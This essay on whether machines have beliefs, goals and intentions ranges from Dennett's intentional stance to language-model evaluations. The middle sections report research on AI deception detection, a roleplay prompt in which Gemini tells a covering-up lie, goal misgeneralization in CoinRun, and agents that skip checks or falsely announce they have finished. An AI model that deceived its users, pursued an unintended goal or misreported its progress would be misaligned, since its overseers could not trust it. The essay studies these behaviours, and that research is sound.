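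Dennett also thinks that people who find a predictive pattern of this kind have thereby found a causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by come to believe predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does. This fits List and Menzies's difference-making account, on which the threat to the bishop caused its retreat.

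The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett answers with a second set of frames, which he began by scattering black dots more thickly around five points along the row. He repeatedly placed a small window at random and gave all the dots in it whichever colour most of them had. Fairly sharp bars appeared, and "five black bars" predicts these dots well even though no rule for bars produced them. Beliefs may likewise look more definite than anything in the brain because people use separate words and sentences to report them.

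One can accept that such patterns are real without accepting that having a belief is nothing more than fitting one. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes to Dennett and Davidson the bolder thesis that there is no gap between our best judgements about someone's beliefs and desires and the truth about them, so an ideal interpreter could discover exactly what that person believes. Most of the objections challenge this bolder thesis.

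### Thermostats, lookup tables and rival interpretations

The thermostat makes the standard for having beliefs look too low. If fitting the pattern is enough, then anything with a switch and a set point has beliefs, and "the program believes its bishop is in danger" tells us almost nothing. *AI Wellbeing* reports Dennett's reply that ascribing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The thermostat fails this test because its policy fits in one sentence, which the three beliefs ascribed to it only restate. The chess program passes, at least for its opponents. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat has beliefs, but he agrees that ascribing them gains almost nothing, so the dispute is largely about whether to make usefulness part of the definition.

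The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose makers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. An observer would take it for an intelligent person. It also passes the test that Putnam's wall failed, because it has an entry for whatever the person might have typed instead. But the machine only looks up replies, and Block concluded that the intelligence it displays belongs to the people who compiled the list.

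No one could build this machine. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token messages, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that converses this well must store far less and compute the rest, so good conversation is still evidence of some inner organisation. But this does not answer Block, who was asking what intelligence is, not what counts as evidence for it.

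Someone who defines belief by interpretation can accept that the table has beliefs or add a condition that excludes it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two versions of the interpreter's task. Davidson's interpreter works out beliefs, desires and meanings from facts about behaviour, while the philosopher David Lewis's interpreter starts from all the physical facts, which can include the mechanisms inside. Lewis's interpreter could therefore tell the table from a machine that reasons. Excluding the table in this way seems the better answer, but it gives up some of the view's original appeal because it brings back the questions about a machine's insides that the intentional stance had seemed to avoid.

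The table also matters to people who study deception in AI systems, because it illustrates how a clear pattern in a system's behaviour may have no counterpart inside it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine storing a language model's outputs in a large table. We might classify some of the stored replies as strategic deception based on behaviour, but a detector that examined the table's internals would have nothing to find, because the entries containing lies need not share any internal feature.

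Another difficulty is that observers can ascribe different beliefs and goals to a machine and still predict the same behavior. Suppose a chess program scores a bishop at 3.25 points and a knight at 3, and so tends to avoid exchanging bishops for knights. One observer says that it wants to keep its bishops. Another says that it wants only to win and believes that bishops help it win. Both predict the same moves, and the program contains only the scores, which fit either interpretation. This would not trouble Davidson, who compares such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

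Dennett thinks the disagreement can go deeper. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella in different ways and bet on what she will do. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right 80 times and both are wrong 6 times. They disagree in the other 14, and each is right in 7 of those, so each predicts 87 cases correctly. If there is no pattern in who wins the disputed cases, neither can use them to improve his theory. Yet one of those cases might be as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

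McCarthy considers it unlikely that radically different interpretations would work equally well for any system of practical interest. He compares finding beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which could have two solutions in principle but almost never does unless it is very short. If this happened often with beliefs, he adds, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. Dennett shows only that stable disagreement is possible, and McCarthy's optimism seems reasonable for people, because their long histories and familiar needs rule out most rival interpretations. Interpreters of a language model have much less of this evidence.

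### Language models and quasi-beliefs

People now take the intentional stance in ordinary work with language models. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who realises that Google's model Gemini thinks he is using one tool to manage his project when he is using another. He mentions the right tool in the prompt and tries again. As with McCarthy's heating system, he works out what to fix by ascribing a false belief to the machine.

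In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes quasi-interpretivism, which uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" to describe such cases without first settling what belief is. He uses the interpretationists' definition of belief to define quasi-belief instead, because most philosophers do not think that being interpretable in the right way is enough for belief. Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-desires to give the most helpful answer and quasi-believes that a certain solution is the most helpful, it will give that solution, other things being equal.

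Chalmers admits that simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, can quasi-believe that the apartment has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks this makes quasi-beliefs too easy to have. By this standard ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about the people who typed to it, and Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern model differ in more than degree. This is a fair complaint if someone wants a theory of machine minds, but it is less damaging to a term meant to let people discuss what a model will do while they postpone that theory. Chalmers's definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief, so the term would become misleading if people began to use it to mean "not a real belief".

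Congdon also objects that the pattern may not last long enough to be worth describing. If a user tells the model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. He would rather call this a highly context-sensitive prediction than a psychological state.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar problem in experiments. They needed clear cases in which a model says something it believes to be false, and researchers often produce these by putting the model in a story. In one test from the MASK benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents and covering up an incident. The president then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The benchmark would classify this answer as dishonest, but Smith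 and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet the MASK prompts in real use. All but one rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking may itself have made the models suspicious. They also followed the test with the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model to describe itself. Gemini almost always dropped the character and identified itself as Gemini.

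A different prompt had a much more lasting effect. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to admit otherwise. Strong evidence against the claim could change its answer, as could prompts designed to break through a model's instructions. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, so they tentatively conclude that the original prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, and that Gemini was not merely obeying instructions. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and a researcher who labelled it deceptive would be wrong.

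Smith and colleagues accept a version of the intentional stance, on which a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief predicts its behaviour. They worry that interpreters of language models can take too little for granted when working out what the models believe. Someone who knows what an animal wants can infer its beliefs from what it does, and it is usually safe to assume that an animal wants to eat and avoid danger. Nobody is as sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A model that only converses also gives no evidence apart from its words, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believed.

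Chalmers partly concedes the objection from instability. Where a model's behaviour is too inconsistent, he says, it lacks the relevant quasi-beliefs. But he says interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and he thinks experience with current models shows enough consistency to support many quasi-beliefs. He also limits the entity that has them to a single conversation, so opposite statements in two conversations need not mean that one believer contradicts itself.

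The experiments give this reply some support. "It believes it is guarding the documents" is a poor predictor, since one sentence from the user can make the model drop the role. "It believes it is Qwen" is better, because it predicts that the model will resist ordinary questioning. The secret agent and Qwen both came from a prompt, so an ascription that depends on context is not necessarily worthless. Ascriptions differ in how much they predict and over what range of situations, just as frames differ in how much noise they contain.

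Chalmers's reply doesn't give Smith and colleagues a way to show that a model lied, however. Researchers usually do this by establishing what the model believes in one conversation and then catching it saying the opposite in another. If a quasi-belief may last only as long as the conversation, the two statements don't prove that the model lied. Smith and colleagues suggest that tool-using agents may provide better evidence, because such a system can say one thing and do another.

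## Trying to reach a goal

To say that a chess program is trying to save its bishop is to predict more than its next move. It implies that the program might fail, that it would have chosen another move if a4 had been occupied, and that it will attend to something else once the bishop is safe. More generally, a system that is trying to reach an end

- can miss it;
- would use different means in different circumstances;
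- corrects its course when an attempt fails;
- stops, or turns to something else, once it succeeds.

Not every attempt shows all four marks. Someone who throws a single dart at a board is trying to hit it, though they have no chance to correct the throw. The marks describe what a system is disposed to do, and a system can have them to a greater or lesser degree. The thermostat has three of them fairly clearly. It fails to reach its goal if someone leaves a window open on a cold day, it switches the heating back on whenever the room cools, and it stops when the room is warm. But it has hardly any means to vary, since it can only turn one heater on or off.

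A ball in a bowl shows why varied means matter. If someone pushes the ball up the side, it rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom, which looks like correction followed by success. But if someone glues a ridge between the ball and the bottom, the ball stays stuck against the ridge, whereas a mouse would go around it to reach cheese at the bottom.

A can opener's function is to open cans, but it doesn't try to open them. If it slips off the rim, nothing in the opener responds, and the person holding it has to try again. Optimising a thing for a purpose doesn't make it try to achieve that purpose either. Engineers may test hundreds of helmets to find the one with the least drag, but the helmet they choose isn't trying to reduce drag. This distinction is easy to miss in trained machines. A machine player optimised for a reward may really be trying to do something, but not necessarily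 to get that reward.

### Feedback from the goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), the best-known early attempt to explain purpose in engineering terms, calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

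Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards a final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but a gun can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

What the torpedo has is negative feedback, which means that its distance from the goal controls its behaviour in a way that reduces the distance. For the thermostat, that distance is the error

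e = 20 − T

where T is the temperature of the room in degrees. The thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep e close to zero. Feedback need not continue throughout an action. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any further signal from the frog to guide the strike, but it needed such signals in order to aim.

The account also explains one way trying goes wrong. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and turns too far. The light then produces a stronger signal to turn back, the machine overshoots by more on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

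Their classification allows only active behaviour to be purposeful. It excludes the ball in the bowl as passive because all the energy of its rolling comes from whoever pushed it. This seems to be the wrong reason. They also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the bird controls energy that comes from the air, so a bird that soars home to its nest would have no purpose in doing so.

Another difficulty is that their definition of feedback requires signals from the goal. A torpedo can follow the sound of its target, but a chess program searching for a forced checkmate receives no signal from a checkmate ten moves away, and there may be no forced checkmate to find. The program gets its signals from the current position and compares possible future positions with a standard stored in its code. Similarly, a thermostat senses the room's actual temperature, but the target of 20 degrees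 comes from its setting. The account therefore needs an internal standard for success as well as signals from outside.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they do not think that human purposes are a matter of interpretation. They call it a physiological fact that people who decide to drink a glass of water select the purpose and not the particular muscle movements. They don't explain what the equivalent fact would be in a torpedo.

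### Whether the system would change its policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It adds that only such a system can be said to be trying to influence something systematically. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it fits the pipe by accident and would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

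Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

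and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two chances change places, and a mouse that wants cheese should set off to the left.

The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish a change that lasts over many trials, which the mouse can learn about, from a change in a single trial, which it can't. An experimenter makes a lasting change, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and checks whether its policy is different.

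The thermostat fails this test, so by this definition it is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the new heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most players trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is fixed once training is over, so the agent is usually the whole training process and not the trained player.

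The test is easy to apply to a chess program, though they do not discuss one. Suppose a new rule forbids pawns to capture bishops in the position where the program has its bishop on b5. Only pawns guard the Black knight on c6, so the bishop can now take it without being recaptured. If the part of the program that lists legal moves includes the new rule, the value of this capture rises from 0 to 3, and the program takes the knight instead of retreating. No one has to change how it searches or scores positions. It adapts because it works out the consequences of its moves each time, whereas the thermostat responds to cold in the same way whatever the effect.

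Changing the list of legal moves could fairly be described as rebuilding the program, rather than giving it new information, if the rules are scattered through its code. That description fits less well if the program reads the rules from a file, the same way it reads the opponent's moves. The distinction is even harder to draw for a language model, because its policy takes text as input. If a user writes that "left" and "right" have been swapped, the model can act differently even though training has ended and its internal settings are fixed.

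Passing the test once is also rather easy. An engineer could add a rule to the thermostat that reverses its signal whenever the room gets colder with the heater on. This thermostat would still work after the rewiring, but not with a heater that worked only on alternate days. It therefore makes more sense to ask how wide a range of changes a system can adapt to than whether it adapts at all.

### How much a goal improves prediction

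The intentional stance suggests a different measure, which is how well someone can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a goal, expressed as a utility function U that assigns a number to each outcome. A system may pursue the goal competently or badly, so for every possible average level of success they construct a model policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then see how well the best of these model policies predicts what the system does. In slightly simplified notation,

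MEG(π, U) = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(D | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and p ranges over the model policies. The sum is over the system's decisions D, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For each decision, x is what the system observes beforehand and n is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the assumed goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well chance predicts it.

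Suppose cheese appears at random on the left or right, and a mouse goes towards it 8 times in 10. The model policy that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while a coin toss gets ln ½, or about −0.69. The difference is

MEG = ln 2 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.19 nats

where H is the binary entropy again, this time with natural logarithms. A nat is the unit of information that goes with them, and it is about 1.44 bits.

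| Chance of going towards the cheese | Score in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The scores for separate decisions add up, so ten choices like the mouse's would score about 1.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is directed at the goal rather than random. A mouse that avoids the cheese 8 times in 10 also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead, which would also distinguish a working thermostat from one whose heater cools the room.

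In a simulated grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind, the score for an optimal policy fell as the goal grew from one square to four. When a goal is easy to reach, many policies reach it, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, as a policy for a narrower goal would.

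The ball in the bowl is a problem for this account. Let D be the direction in which the ball rolls, left or right, and let the goal be to get nearer the bottom. The ball always rolls the right way, so it gets the full 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. MEG tests only whether the goal predicts behaviour better than chance, whereas Dennett requires that ascribing beliefs and desires predict it better than a physical description does, and gravity predicts the ball's motion perfectly well. One could refuse to count the ball's direction as a decision, but that requires a way to recognise decisions. The causal account provides one, and it excludes the ball because the ball has no policy that would change if rolling left took it somewhere else.

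The result also depends on which outcomes the goal concerns. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. We therefore learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A low score can also mislead if the system is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure.

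### The coin and the end of the level

Even when a system is clearly pursuing something, observers may be wrong about what it is pursuing. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the original version, a character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only way to get a reward.

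In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a player on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The player generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Similarly, a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

The CoinRun player was trained to collect coins, but it behaved as if it was trying to reach the end of the level. Both goals required the same moves on the training levels, so no measure of how well a goal predicted those moves could have distinguished them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that the 2021 study's definition of such cases requires that the player's behaviour be better explained by a goal-directed policy than by one without goals, and that the player earn little reward.

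A player that runs right will pick up many coins in passing, so getting the coin more than half the time is poor evidence that it was trying to. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a baseline agent got the randomly placed coin 55.50% of the time, and a player with standard training got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. That small advantage may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A new training method, which also let the player explore 50 of the altered levels without any information about reward, raised the player's success rate to 71.70%.

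More varied training helps as well. In the 2021 experiments, the player was less likely to ignore the coin if it had sometimes been placed at random during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce a player that could find coins anywhere.

"Reach the end" may not be the right description of the first player's goal either. "Keep moving right" predicts the same behaviour, because the end is always on the right. Telling the two apart would require a level that ends somewhere else. If the player ran past that end, "trying to reach the end" would be wrong, and it might be better to say that the player had a habit of running right and was good at staying alive.

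### How hard language models try

If a language model does badly at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R\* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 is therefore possible for a model that fails, provided that it did as well as it could.

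The tasks use toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm, it improves on random choice by 1.2 cm when it could have improved by 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

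Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks:

- build the tallest two-block tower, after measuring the blocks as often as one likes with an instrument that gives noisy readings;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible;
- work out such a division and also build it, in a world that replaces 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia;
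- do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate R\*, they tested each ability separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks from three to five.

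Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it may not have been real. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so.

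The length of the larger task doesn't fully explain this. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did not reach the level its abilities allowed.

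What these results mean depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model makes a full effort on the small tests; if it doesn't, R\* is too low and GD too high. The second is that the goal in the prompt is the only one that matters. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once could be making little effort to build a tall tower or a lot of effort to be quick. This is another form of the CoinRun problem, because a low score for one goal doesn't show that the system has no other goal.

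All eight models are now old, and the study excluded models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the environment's replies. Work from 2026 still reports shortcomings in the same areas. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the models it studied did not consistently keep pursuing a goal when they met obstacles. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes earlier experiments in simulated stock trading in which several language-model agents drifted from their assigned goal, mainly because of pattern-matching.

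Agents also have difficulty stopping at the right time. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as collecting a required number of distinct items from a software repository, and used a separate checker to count the valid ones. An agent could make sensible moves and still submit duplicates or announce too early that it had finished. When a surrounding program kept track of verified progress, agents completed 69–78% of the collection tasks without submitting any duplicates. In another set of tasks, a similar program raised success from zero to 25–50%. In these cases, the model and the program together stopped on success much more often than the model alone, which didn't do so reliably.

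Failure can also come from false beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a goal square in grids drawn as text. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids, but only 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

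Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games. The key looks more like a distraction than a second goal, since the model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs.

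The researchers trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid, as the model represented it, from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct in the reconstructed one. A model that moves the wrong way because it represents the goal in the wrong place is still trying to reach it, so this result suggests that many of the errors don't show a lack of trying.

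The evidence is weaker than it first appears. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some mistakes will match the reconstruction by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did, at about 87% against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred location to a single square, and the match improved when they allowed several candidate squares. But when they altered the model's activity in a single layer, at the points where they had read off the grid, its behaviour did not change, so they have not shown that the model uses this information to choose a move.

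### Whether trying depends on a frame of reference

The boundary drawn around a system has already changed several answers. A thermostat fails the causal test alone and passes it together with its designers, and a language model may stop on success only with the help of another program. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency except relative to a reference frame. They understand agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they argue that each of its four conditions requires a choice:

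- where the boundary lies between the system and its environment;
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its actions;
- what makes a goal meaningful;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

The third choice matters most for trying. People can describe anything that has outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" could be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing observers that it is a rock. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Researchers therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

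Abel and colleagues are right that a measurement of goal-directedness has to specify its boundary and variables. On MEG, for example, the same system can score nearly zero for one set of outcomes and the maximum for another. They also call these choices arbitrary, but their arguments don't establish that. The speed of a train also depends on the frame of reference, but choosing a different frame doesn't make the train arrive earlier, and physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet rigorously defined a frame or formally proved their claim. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done.

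Some of the conflicts between frames are also only apparent. "The thermostat would not adapt" and "the thermostat and its designers would adapt" are both true, because they are about different systems. Other frames can be compared by how well they predict behaviour, which Abel and colleagues suggest as a possible principle for choosing among them. Once the coin has moved, "it is trying to reach the end" predicts the original CoinRun player's behaviour better than "it is trying to get the coin", whichever description an observer prefers. The rock's supposed goal of rolling downhill predicts nothing that gravity doesn't, and a rock stopped by a fallen log will not look for a way round it.

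## Planning and intending

A system can try to reach a goal without working out in advance how to get there. A mouse can find cheese by turning, at each step, towards the side where the smell is stronger. A plan is a represented sequence of steps that guides action. A river has no plan, because nothing in it represents the bends it takes on its way to the sea. If someone memorises the way to a museum and then wanders at random, the steps she memorised aren't a plan either, because they don't guide her.

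People use the word "planning" for three things that machines do. A chess program computes a plan by searching through possible moves. A trained network may have a plan in its internal activity, even though nobody wrote a search procedure for it. A chat model can write out a plan in text. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a network could have a plan that it never writes out, and a chat model could write a plan that has no effect on what it does next.

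### A plan from a search

Suppose a chess program is playing White, and its only sensible moves are to castle or to take a pawn with its queen. A black rook defends the pawn. The program counts a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9, and it looks ahead two moves, its own and Black's reply. To keep the search tree small, this example allows Black only two replies to each move.

| White's move | Black's reply | Points for White |
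| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes pawn | Rook takes queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | Black advances another pawn | 1 |
| White castles | Black moves the rook | 0 |
| White castles | Black advances another pawn | 0 |

The program scores each move by the result of Black's best reply. Taking the pawn scores −8 and castling scores 0, so it castles. A program that looked only one move ahead would take the pawn.

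The program represented the rook taking the queen and chose a move to prevent this. Most of what a search represents is therefore not part of any plan. The plan is the line of moves the program predicts if both sides play their best.

A simple program discards such a line, along with the rest of the search tree, after each move and makes a new plan on its next turn. When the program from the earlier sections retreats its bishop to a4, a deeper search may have found that Black will attack it again by moving a pawn to b5, and that the bishop can then go to b3. When the pawn arrives on b5, the program searches again from the beginning. If it moves the bishop to b3, it does so because that move has come out best again, not because it is following its earlier plan.

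### Why intending is more than wanting

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman centred his account of intention on keeping to plans. Someone can rationally want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it painting the kitchen, while knowing that there isn't time for both, but she makes a mistake if she intends to do both.

Once she has decided to paint, her intention affects her in ways that a mere desire wouldn't. It gives her a problem to solve, since she has to buy the paint by Friday. It rules out conflicting options, such as accepting an invitation to lunch. It also tends to persist, so she doesn't reconsider every time she thinks of the sea, although she might if the kitchen ceiling fell in. Bratman thought people need intentions because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with one another and with their own later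 selves.

He also argued that trying to do something does not always involve intending to do it. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for each makes sense, because it improves his chance of hitting one. But he can't rationally intend to hit each of them, because he knows that these intentions could not both succeed. Trying, unlike intending, doesn't require this consistency.

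Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned "choice with commitment" into a logical definition in 1990. The central idea is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that something be so if

- it believes that this is not so now;
- it has the goal that this be so later;
- it will not give up the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible.

To intend an action is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of having done it after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes doing it by accident.

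Cohen and Levesque joke about a household robot that is allowed to drop a goal once nobody can achieve it, and that takes this rule too literally. When its owner asks for a beer, the robot fetches the last bottle and smashes it on the floor, after which it may drop the goal. A rule about when to drop a goal is therefore not enough, because the goal also has to guide what the robot does in the meantime. They also define a weaker kind of commitment, which an agent can drop if the reason for it disappears, for example if the owner no longer wants a beer.

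### Programs that store intentions

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed these ideas into a design for working programs, called belief-desire-intention programs. Suppose such a program controls a robot that has to take a parcel from the post room to room 12.

| What the program stores | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The parcel is in the post room; the lift is working |
| Desires, or goals | The parcel is in room 12; the battery is charged |
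| A library of plans | To reach another floor, if the lift is working, take the lift |
| Intentions | The plans it has adopted, and how far it has got with each |

The program runs in a loop. It takes in new events, finds the plans in its library that fit them, chooses among these, adds its choice to its intentions and carries out a step. It then drops any intention that it believes has succeeded or become impossible. If the lift breaks down, the robot gives up its intention to take the lift but keeps its intention to deliver the parcel. It must then find another way up, and its library may contain a plan for using the goods ramp.

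Rao and Georgeff distinguished programs by when they drop an intention. A blindly committed robot keeps its intention until it believes that the parcel has arrived. A single-minded one also gives up if it believes that it can't deliver the parcel, and an open-minded one gives up if delivering the parcel is no longer among its goals. Which policy works best depends on the surroundings. David Kinny and Georgeff compared such policies in 1991 in a simulated world where opportunities to score appeared and vanished. Agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that frequently reconsidered did better when it changed fast.

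Any evidence that these machines have intentions has to come from what the part of memory called "intentions" does, not from its name. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers named parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" and then credited the programs with understanding and goals. The robot would behave in the same way if someone renamed its store of intentions "list 4". That store keeps the robot pursuing the same goals and makes it look for ways to achieve them, as Bratman requires. But the simplest programs of this kind don't check whether a new intention conflicts with an old one, so they don't meet his requirement of consistency. They also choose among plans that people wrote, whereas a chess program works out new ones.

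### Intended effects and side effects

Suppose the robot's shortest route to room 12 takes it past a vase, which it knocks over and breaks. Its camera had detected the vase, and its software had predicted the collision. It is natural to say that the robot intended to deliver the parcel and did not intend to break the vase, but its predictions included both events.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a test for whether an agent intends an outcome in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot express how much an agent values an outcome or what it would have done if things had been different, and their test uses both. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues put the idea slightly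 differently in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), where an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed under it.

In symbols, let U(a) be the value that the agent expects from its action a, and let U(a′ | O) be the value that it would expect from another action a′ if O were bound to turn out as it does under a. The agent intends O if, for some available a′,

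U(a′ | O) ≥ U(a)

Suppose the robot assigns 10 points to delivering the parcel and none to the vase. It subtracts 1 point for the time the short route takes and 4 for the long route.

| Action | As things are | If the vase will break anyway | If the parcel will arrive anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The robot did not intend to break the vase, because it would still take the short route if the vase were going to break anyway. It did intend the delivery, since it would do better to stay put if the parcel were going to arrive without its help.

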